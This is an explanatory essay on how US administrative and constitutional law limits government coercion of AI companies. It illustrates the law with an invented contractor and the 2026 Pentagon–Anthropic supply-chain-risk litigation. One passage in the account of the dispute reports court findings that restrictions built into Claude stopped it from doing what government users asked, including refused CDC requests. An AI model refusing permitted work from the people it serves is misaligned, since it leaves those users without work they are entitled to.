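# Administrative Law as a Check on Government Pressure on AI Companies

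## What must the US government do before it penalises a company?

US administrative law governs what federal agencies may do and how they must do it. It covers the Pentagon, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and many smaller agencies, and applies to decisions on anything from grazing permits to weapons. It affects artificial intelligence companies because the government buys their products, controls some of their exports and can investigate them. A frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, may refuse to do something that officials want but no law requires. If officials then use or threaten government power to make it comply, that is executive coercion.

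Hard bargaining breaks no rule by itself, but officials need legal authority to penalise a company and may have to defend the penalty in court. How much this restrains them came into dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded the AI lab Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain. A federal district court in California ruled for the company in August. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government in a parallel case under another statute, as Morse (2026) recounts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed it as still open in November.

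Officials can put pressure on an AI company in several ways. An agency can decline to buy from the company, cancel a contract or insist on new terms. Blacklisting gofurther by shutting the company out of future government work, and it sometimes scares off private customers too. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make a company put defence orders ahead of others. Export controls let the government require a licence before chips, software or technical data go abroad. Investigators can require documents and testimony, which takes up a company's money and attention even if no charge follows. Officials can also threaten any of these measures in a meeting or on social media, without signing anything.

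### Where the power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute, and the statute's wording sets their limits. The Congressional Research Service's guide for Congress, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This helps a company less where Congress has left officials a choice, for instance by letting them act when they find it "appropriate". The judge then decides the limits of that choice and checks that officials acted reasonably within them.

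Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946 to set common rules for agencies and for the courts that review them. It applies in addition to the separate statutes. Its most practical effect is to let people sue the government. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and a 1976 amendment to the APA gave that consent for suits seeking court orders, but not for those seeking money damages. The APA also bars agencies from imposing a sanction except "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law".

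The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) gives companies only limited protection. The Supreme Court does not count the President as an agency, so a company cannot use the APA against a presidential order itself, only against the agencies that carry it out. The APA also does not guarantee a hearing to every company that an agency penalises. Its best-known procedure, publishing a draft and taking comments, applies to general rules. When officials single out one firm, most of the required steps come from the particular statute and the agency's own regulations, and judges may not add steps beyond those the law requires.

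The Constitution can require more of the government than the statute does. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person, including a company, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process means that the government must give notice of what it intends and why, and a real chance to answer, normally before the penalty takes effect. Congress cannot waive this right on a company's behalf. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for Anthropic, relied on a 2001 case about an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had listed as a terrorist organisation. In that case, the D.C. Circuit found that the department had followed the terrorism statute correctly but had still violated the group's due process rights.

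### What a company can take to court

To sue over a hostile government action, a company must show a concrete injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Under the APA, it must also generally wait for a "final agency action", a phrase from section 704 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, where Congress codified the APA. *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a guide from ACUS, the government's advisory body on procedure, explains that courts review preliminary steps only when they review the final action.

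The Supreme Court set two conditions for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative view does not count, and it must determine rights or obligations or carry legal consequences. An action can meet both conditions without punishing anybody. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had formally found that a company's land contained federally protected waters. The Court treated the finding as final because it affected the company's legal position, even though the company had not been fined or lost a permit.

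The form of an announcement does not always decide whether a court will review it. Courts have often refused to review press releases and negotiating positions, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop considering a whole class of pesticide studies, because the announcement bound the companies that relied on them. Small differences in wording can also decide a claim. In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found final action by the Treasury, which had announced that it was terminating all use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic lost its APA claim against the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had suspended access "until further guidance".

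Courts cannot review a few agency decisions even when they are final. Congress can bar review by statute, though judges presume that it did not mean to. It can also define a power so loosely that a court has "no law to apply", which leaves the decision to the agency. This exception usually covers an agency's decision not to prosecute somebody, and it covered a CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee in the "interests of the United States". The Supreme Court calls the exception narrow, and Congressional Research Service lawyers treat it that way.

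### One letter and five questions

Once a case is properly in court, the judge asks a fairly stable set of questions. Most correspond to a ground in section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" defective agency action.

| Question | Where it appears in the APA |
|---|---|
| Did a law authorise the act? | 706(2)(C): action beyond statutory authority |
| Did the agency take the steps the law required? | 706(2)(D): action without required procedure |
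| Did the company get notice and a chance to respond? | 706(2)(B): action contrary to a constitutional right |
| Do the record and the reasons support the decision? | 706(2)(A): action that is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion |
| What can the court order? | 706 for the final result, 705 for temporary relief |

Section 706 has two more grounds. After a formal hearing required by statute, the agency needs "substantial evidence" for its findings, and in rare cases a judge may decide the facts afresh. Neither ground usually matters to a company that has received a letter but no hearing.

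Larkfield Systems is an invented company with fifteen employees that sells a program for tracking spare parts. A federal agency uses the program, as do four of the agency's contractors. The head of the agency signs a letter barring Larkfield from all the agency's contracts, with immediate effect and no end date. The letter's only stated reason is that the company "presents an unacceptable security risk". The agency posts the letter on its website. The letter is final agency action because the head of the agency has made a decision and Larkfield can no longer bid. If a purchasing officer had instead emailed to warn that the agency was "reviewing the relationship", a judge would probably have dismissed a suit by Larkfield.

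The agency's lawyers point to a statute (also invented) that lets the agency head exclude a supplier whose product endangers the agency's computer systems. The judge interprets the statute independently. It applies if the program has a flaw that lets intruders in, but not if the agency's real complaint is that Larkfield delivers late or that its founder is rude. The authority the agency needs also depends on what it did. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so Larkfield would have had little to argue about if the agency had merely let its contract run out and bought something else. Barring a company from competing at all needs more authority than declining to buy from it. If the letter had also ordered the four contractors to drop Larkfield from work unrelated to the agency, the agency would have needed a further power, which this statute does not contain.

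Suppose the statute does cover the case. It also requires the agency head, before excluding anyone, to consult the agency's security office and to find in writing that no milder measure would do. Nobody consulted the office, and the letter contains no such finding. Larkfield does not win automatically, because section 706 directs courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", meaning that a harmless error does not invalidate a decision. The agency will argue that the security office would have agreed anyway. In the California case, Judge Lin applied the Ninth Circuit's strict version, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure used or the substance of the decision. The agency loses under that test, since the office might have suggested a software patch. Copying the statute's phrase about milder measures into the letter would not have helped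 much. Judge Lin treated a bare recital of that kind as a failure to make the finding, because nothing in the file showed that anyone had weighed an alternative.

Whether Larkfield should have had a warning depends first on whether it lost anything that the Fifth Amendment protects. It has no constitutional right to a government contract, and damage to its reputation is not enough on its own. But under the stigma-plus doctrine, damage to reputation triggers due process when it is joined to the loss of a legal right or status. Here, the public accusation came with the loss of the right to compete for work on the same footing as other firms. The judge then applies the Supreme Court's balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much further procedure would reduce it, and the burden of that procedure on the government.

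The agency would probably only have to send Larkfield a letter setting out the accusation and the unclassified evidence, and give it a couple of weeks to reply in writing. It does not have to hold anything like a trial. A written reply might be enough to prevent a mistake. If the agency had tested an old version of the program, for example, Larkfield could quickly point that out. If the matter were urgent, say because the program was leaking passwords at the time, the agency could switch it off at once and hear from Larkfield afterwards.

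The one-line reason is the letter's weakest point. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and drew a rational connection between them and its action, not whether it made the best choice. This test comes from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. An agency fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or gave one too implausible to be a mere difference of view. The company bears the burden of persuasion, and judges give agencies extra deference on technical predictions.

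To apply the test, the judge looks at the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Suppose Larkfield's file holds an eight-month-old security test, which the program passed, and two emails about a late delivery. Nothing there supports the letter. In court, the agency's lawyers mention that a foreign investor owns a tenth of the company. This may be true and even worrying, but the judge must assess the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time and cannot uphold it on better grounds offered later. By contrast, a file with two failed tests and a page from an engineer explaining why a patch would not fix the flaw would probably satisfy most judges, including those who would have tried the patch first.

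Judges usually consider only the agency's record, but there are exceptions, which matter when a company suspects that the official reason is not the real one. Judges can admit outside evidence to understand a technical subject or if the company shows that the agency acted in bad faith. Judge Lin also accepted sworn statements from outside the record on Anthropic's constitutional claims, which follow their own rules of evidence. A company that argues only under the APA will often be limited to the papers the agency kept.

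If Larkfield wins, the judge will usually cancel the bar, a remedy called vacatur. The judge may instead send the decision back for the agency to fix and leave the bar in force in the meantime. The judge can also issue an injunction, an order forbidding the agency to enforce the bar or repeat it. Larkfield cannot get damages under the APA for the contracts it missed. If it wins because the agency's procedure or reasons were inadequate, the agency can try again with proper notice and a fuller record.

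All this takes months, which a firm of fifteen people may not have. Larkfield would therefore ask for a temporary order in the first week. Section 705 lets a court postpone an agency action as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury while the case runs, and a preliminary injunction serves much the same purpose. For either, the judge estimates from an incomplete file who is likely to win, and weighs the harm to each side and to the public. The court can refuse even if it accepts that the company is being hurt. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined for the time being to pause Anthropic's designation even though it thought the company would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

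A final judgment settles the claims themselves. In APA cases it often comes without a trial, through summary judgment, which Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes as "a final decision on the merits based on papers". The judge grants summary judgment when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts. They seldom do in a case like Larkfield's, because both sides are arguing over the same small file. The losing side can still appeal.

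## What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about why they fell out, but they dispute little about what each of them did. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presented nearly all the events as undisputed facts, some of them based on sworn statements by Anthropic staff that the government did not contest.

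### Claude in government before the dispute

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a general-purpose language model. US intelligence and defence agencies began using it in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Defence contractors also built Claude into products and services they sold to the government.

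The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central purchasing, gave Claude the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified data. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The administrative record contains no sign that anyone at the Pentagon regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

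Anthropic required customers to accept a usage policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit later described the second as the possibility that Claude would itself identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

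### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy. He instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. The heading of that passage included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

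Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from early December to 4 March. They exchanged draft clauses, and Judge Lin found the tone consistently respectful. Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay arguing for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he returned to the subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

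Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not mention any flaw in Claude's safety or security.

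At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" and made two threats. The first threat was to immediately designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that using a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets the government exclude that supplier. Hegseth added that he would keep Anthropic from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency. The second threat was to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

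Amodei said in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and others were beyond what the technology could safely do.

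### The acts of 27 February to early March

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on his social media site Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He said the government would not do business with the company again, and that agencies already relying on its products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the military, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

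A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over military operations, and wrote that he was directing the department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also went well beyond the department's own purchases, writing that, with immediate effect, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this covered a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails. The post said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and ended with "This decision is final."

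Hegseth had not yet made the formal finding that a designation needs. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* took his wording as a sign that he had already decided, but he signed the determination only on 3 March. A four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before supplied the reasons. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each resting on a different statute:

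- **Section 3252** (10 U.S.C. 3252) is a defence procurement statute. Hegseth wrote that using Anthropic's products in the department's "covered systems" presented a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Covered systems are information systems for national security purposes such as intelligence, command of forces and weapons. The government's lawyers later described the legal effect as excluding Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving such systems. The exclusion began at once and had no end date. Anthropic had thirty days to appeal to the department.
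- **Section 4713** (41 U.S.C. 4713) belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and also bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, Krumins and Ligon report, and prohibited other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

Both letters were narrower than Hegseth's post. They concerned what the Pentagon bought, directly or through contractors, and did not bar a company that made boots for the military from using Claude in its own office. Anthropic did not see the determination behind the letters until after it had sued.

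The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered all current and future contracts with defence companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memorandum to 5 March. The D.C. Circuit's opinion dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September. On 11 September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

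The negotiations continued for a few more hours. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. The same day, The Information, a technology news site, published what it presented as an internal memo by Amodei from 27 February. In it, he called the safety terms that OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump.

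### How the civilian agencies complied

Most agencies acted on the President's post without a further order. That same Friday, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies, and announced that it "stands with the President". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", which gave the President's wishes as the reason.

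Other agencies followed within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model on the Saturday, and the Treasury announced its withdrawal on the Monday. Homeland Security set up firewall blocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave instructions to take Claude off the website so that nobody could see or use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause any work that used the company's AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs only suspended access. None of the internal messages that Judge Lin described records an agency looking for a security flaw in Claude before dropping it.

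The measures soon affected private business. Defence contractors began to review whether they could keep using Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, would eliminate at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

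Yet the government kept some ties with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to press reports from about that time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use Mythos. By then a court order had blocked much of the February ban.

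### What each side says the dispute was about

The Pentagon argues that elected and appointed officials decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic had prohibited. On this view, the Pentagon objected to the vendor having a veto, whatever it covered. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a similar argument. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company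 becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The government also cited specific incidents. Michael stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition, which a commander in combat may not be able to do. He also stated that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, accepted that this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He added that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

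Anthropic disputes the significance of these episodes. Before 27 February, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. The government's lawyers also repeatedly raised a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

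Anthropic's main argument was that Claude was not fit for the uses it wanted to restrict. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict the values it was founded on. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

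The parties' public statements on surveillance show a narrower disagreement than the posts of 27 February suggest. Both said they did not want mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon regarded existing law as a sufficient safeguard. Anthropic thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance which "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law might permit the surveillance it wanted to prevent. The two sides could have ended their relationship over that difference without a designation. The Pentagon counters that a supplier it could no longer trust was a danger as long as its product remained in military systems, including those of contractors.

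The two sides disagree more sharply about the government's motive. Anthropic calls the measures punishment for its public criticism. The government says it would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three D.C. Circuit judges said a refusal by Anthropic prompted the determination.

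### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Congress requires challenges to section 4713 exclusions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two posts separately, before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The two courts' rulings concern different acts, so neither cancels the other. Judge Lin ruled against the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 exclusion in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

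- **9 March 2026:** Anthropic files both cases. Two days later it asks the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, an order suspending the exclusion while the case runs.
- **26 March:** Judge Lin issues a preliminary injunction against the two posts and the section 3252 designation. She leaves the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means.
- **2 April:** The government appeals against the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, without seeking an emergency stay. That court later puts the appeal on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit rules.
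- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refuses the stay but speeds up the case. Contractors still cannot use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reports.
- **19 May:** Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao hear argument in the D.C. Circuit. The court has briefs from fifteen outside groups or individuals for Anthropic and one for the government.
- **4 June:** Anthropic informs the D.C. Circuit that it has received the government's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion. On 24 June the court joins a second petition by the company, No. 26-1162, to the first, as Krumins and Ligon's docket records.
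- **27 August:** Judge Lin gives summary judgment to Anthropic on most of its claims. The government wins on one constitutional claim about the separation of powers, and on the claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit denies both of Anthropic's petitions. Katsas writes for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissents.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.
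- **21 October:** Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reports that 17 former officials from both parties have filed a brief in support of rehearing. They warn that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors".
- **20 November:** The rehearing petition is still undecided. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

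## What protects an ordinary contractor from being blacklisted?

Federal agencies were cutting off suppliers long before Congress wrote the two supply chain statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. They use a standard procedure, called suspension and debarment, against firms that commit fraud, rig bids or repeatedly fail to deliver. The supply chain statutes let officials skip parts of that procedure.

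### The government as a customer

The law at first gave disappointed suppliers no grounds to sue. In 1936 Congress required companies selling to the government to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins set steel wages for areas that the steel companies considered much too large to be a "locality," and they sued. They lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Company* (1940). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like any private business, may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. He treated the wage rule as Congress's instruction to its own purchasing agents, which gave the steel companies no rights and left them free to sell to other buyers.

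The main point of *Lukens Steel* still holds and helps the Pentagon, though Congress has since passed many laws on how agencies must run contract competitions. A demand that every AI supplier accept "any lawful use" is a term of purchase, and a buyer may decline to buy from a seller who refuses it. Even the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in ruling against the government, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

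The main limit on that freedom comes from a case won by a commodities business, the Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation. It had bought more than $7 million of surplus farm goods for export from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that supports farm prices. In January 1960 the company received a telegram suspending it and its officers while officials investigated the misuse of inspection certificates for goods sent to Brazil. A grand jury indicted Thomas Gonzalez in 1961, and prosecutors later accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. In May 1962 the company received a letter that extended the exclusion, without giving reasons, to five years from the date of the telegram.

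In *Gonzalez v. Freeman*, a 1964 D.C. Circuit case, the government's lawyers relied on *Lukens Steel* to argue that nobody has a right to do business with the government, so the company had lost nothing that a court could protect. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, agreed that there is no such right, but wrote that this "cannot mean that the government can act arbitrarily" when it declares somebody ineligible. The steel companies had challenged a general policy, whereas the Gonzalez company complained that officials had singled it out. Burger wrote that being singled out can lead banks to cut a business's credit, lower its share price, make its creditors nervous and damage its reputation with other firms.

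Burger accepted that the agency could debar dishonest traders even though no statute mentioned debarment, since it could hardly work without that power. But the agency could not make up the procedure case by case. It needed published standards, notice of specific charges, a chance to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and findings based on the resulting record. The agency had done none of this, so the court cancelled the debarments despite the guilty plea. Carmen Gonzalez had an even stronger case, because the agency had not sent her the final letter.

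The decision rests on the farm statute, not on the Constitution. Burger concluded that Congress had not meant to authorise debarment without these safeguards, partly because the opposite reading would raise serious constitutional problems. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), about an aeronautical engineer who lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance based on statements from people he could not question. The Court would not assume that the President or Congress had approved such a procedure when neither had done so explicitly. Where Congress has clearly given officials a shorter procedure, *Gonzalez* does not settle the case, and an AI company has to argue from the Constitution.

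### How debarment works now

*Subpart 9.4* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) now sets detailed rules for what the Commodity Credit Corporation improvised. The FAR governs most federal purchasing, and the council that maintains it has been rewriting all of it since 2025. The *FAR Overhaul* text keeps the section numbers (9.406 for debarment and 9.407 for suspension), the grounds and the main procedures, but raises the threshold for debarment over unpaid taxes from $10,000 to $15,000.

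Agencies adopted the new text one at a time from a model on a government website. The council did not formally publish that model in the Federal Register, according to the National Law Review. It proposed the rewrite of this part as a regular rule on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. By then nearly all agencies were already using the model texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

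Much of the screening happens without any debarment. Before awarding a contract, a purchasing officer must decide that the bidder is "responsible", meaning that it has the money, skills, track record and integrity to do the job. An officer who rejects an otherwise winning bid on this ground usually only has to sign a statement of the reasons. Suspension and debarment require more procedure because they affect every contract in the executive branch rather than just one.

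| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Keeps a firm out during an investigation or prosecution | Keeps a firm out for a fixed term |
| Proof | "Adequate evidence"; an indictment is enough | A conviction or civil judgment, or facts that are more likely than not |
| Start of exclusion | At once | At once, when the agency issues notice that it proposes to debar |
| Time to respond | 30 days from receiving the notice | 30 days from receiving the notice |
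| Length | Up to 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, unless legal proceedings begin | In proportion to the cause, generally no more than three years |

The grounds for debarment include fraud, bribery, bid-rigging, tax evasion, serious breach of a government contract, and hiding overpayments. None of the specific grounds covers a supplier that turns down a new contract term. The nearest is wilful failure to perform a contract it has already signed. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also has a catch-all for anything else serious enough to cast doubt on the firm's current fitness for government work. The Pentagon could have tried to use the catch-all against Anthropic, but it would have had to hear the company's side and then prove its facts.

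Suppose an agency suspects that Larkfield Systems, the invented software firm, faked a security test. The agency's debarring official sends Larkfield a notice that describes the test and names the ground for debarment. Larkfield has 30 days to answer in writing, in person or through a lawyer. It must offer specific facts, such as a laboratory's log showing that the test took place, and not just a general denial. If its answer creates a genuine dispute about an important fact, the agency must let Larkfield appear with counsel, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency must also keep a transcript unless both sides waive it. The agency then prepares written findings. If there is no genuine dispute, the official decides from the written record, normally within 45 days after it closes.

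If a court had already convicted Larkfield of fraud over the test, the company would not get a hearing on the facts. The modern rule thus gives the government some of what it asked for in *Gonzalez*, where it argued that the guilty plea made a hearing pointless.

Even if the fake test were proved, the official would still have to consider whether Larkfield can be trusted now, because the regulation allows debarment only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". Relevant facts include whether the firm reported the problem itself and whether it disciplined the people involved. Larkfield has the burden of proving that it can be trusted. In *Roemer v. Hoffmann* (1976), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia started from Burger's words about the power and prestige of government and concluded that an official "must take great care" to reach the correct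 decision.

Courts enforce these steps. The General Services Administration debarred a man named Friedler partly on two grounds that its notice had not mentioned, both concerning conduct that happened after the agency sent the notice. Venable (2017), a law firm, reports that the court found this unlawful, and that the agency would have needed to send a new notice even if it had used the later conduct only to lengthen the debarment. In *ATL Inc v. United States*, a 1984 case, the Navy had suspended ATL, the lowest bidder for four contracts. ATL wanted the contracts themselves, but the Federal Circuit, which hears many contract appeals, instead kept an injunction over them in place until the Navy gave the company a proper proceeding.

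The ordinary procedure has a major weakness, though, because a company loses its eligibility on the day the agency issues the notice of *proposed* debarment, before it has responded. If Larkfield uses its full 30 days and the official uses the full 45, Larkfield will be excluded for two and a half months before there is a decision. The official may send a warning letter first but does not have to. Under the government's parallel system for grants and loans, a proposal to debar does not by itself exclude anybody (Federal Register, 2024). Agencies can defend the stricter rule for contracts by arguing that they should not have to sign new deals with a suspected fraudster for another month or two. Burger himself left room for a short suspension during an investigation. Still, ordinary contractors do not always get a hearing first, which matters when comparing Anthropic's treatment with ordinary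 debarment.

The rules limit the damage to an excluded contractor. Agencies may let its existing contracts run. Other government contractors may not give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, which they must explain in writing, but they may still buy commercially available off-the-shelf items from it. The rules don't stop them from dealing with it in their private business. Hegseth's post of 27 February forbade "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, so on its face it went further than these rules do even for a company convicted of defrauding the Pentagon.

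### Reputation and the Constitution

An official can do similar harm without using the debarment rules, because calling a company dishonest or dangerous can lead others to avoid it. The stigma-plus doctrine, which grew out of two cases unrelated to contracts, determines whether the Fifth Amendment then requires notice and a hearing.

In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a small Wisconsin city's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to Norma Grace Constantineau for a year. State law let him do this, without a hearing, to people whose drinking caused trouble. The Supreme Court held that the government could not stigmatize her in this way without giving her a chance to respond.

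Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court explained that the stigma alone had not entitled Constantineau to a hearing. She had also lost the legal right to buy alcohol. Police in Louisville had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but never convicted. The Court ruled against him because he could still shop wherever he liked, and if the police had defamed him, he could sue under state law. The dissenters thought that officials could now ruin a person's name without any process, and the distinction does produce odd results. Its practical advantage is that officials can issue warnings and reports without holding a hearing for everyone they mention.

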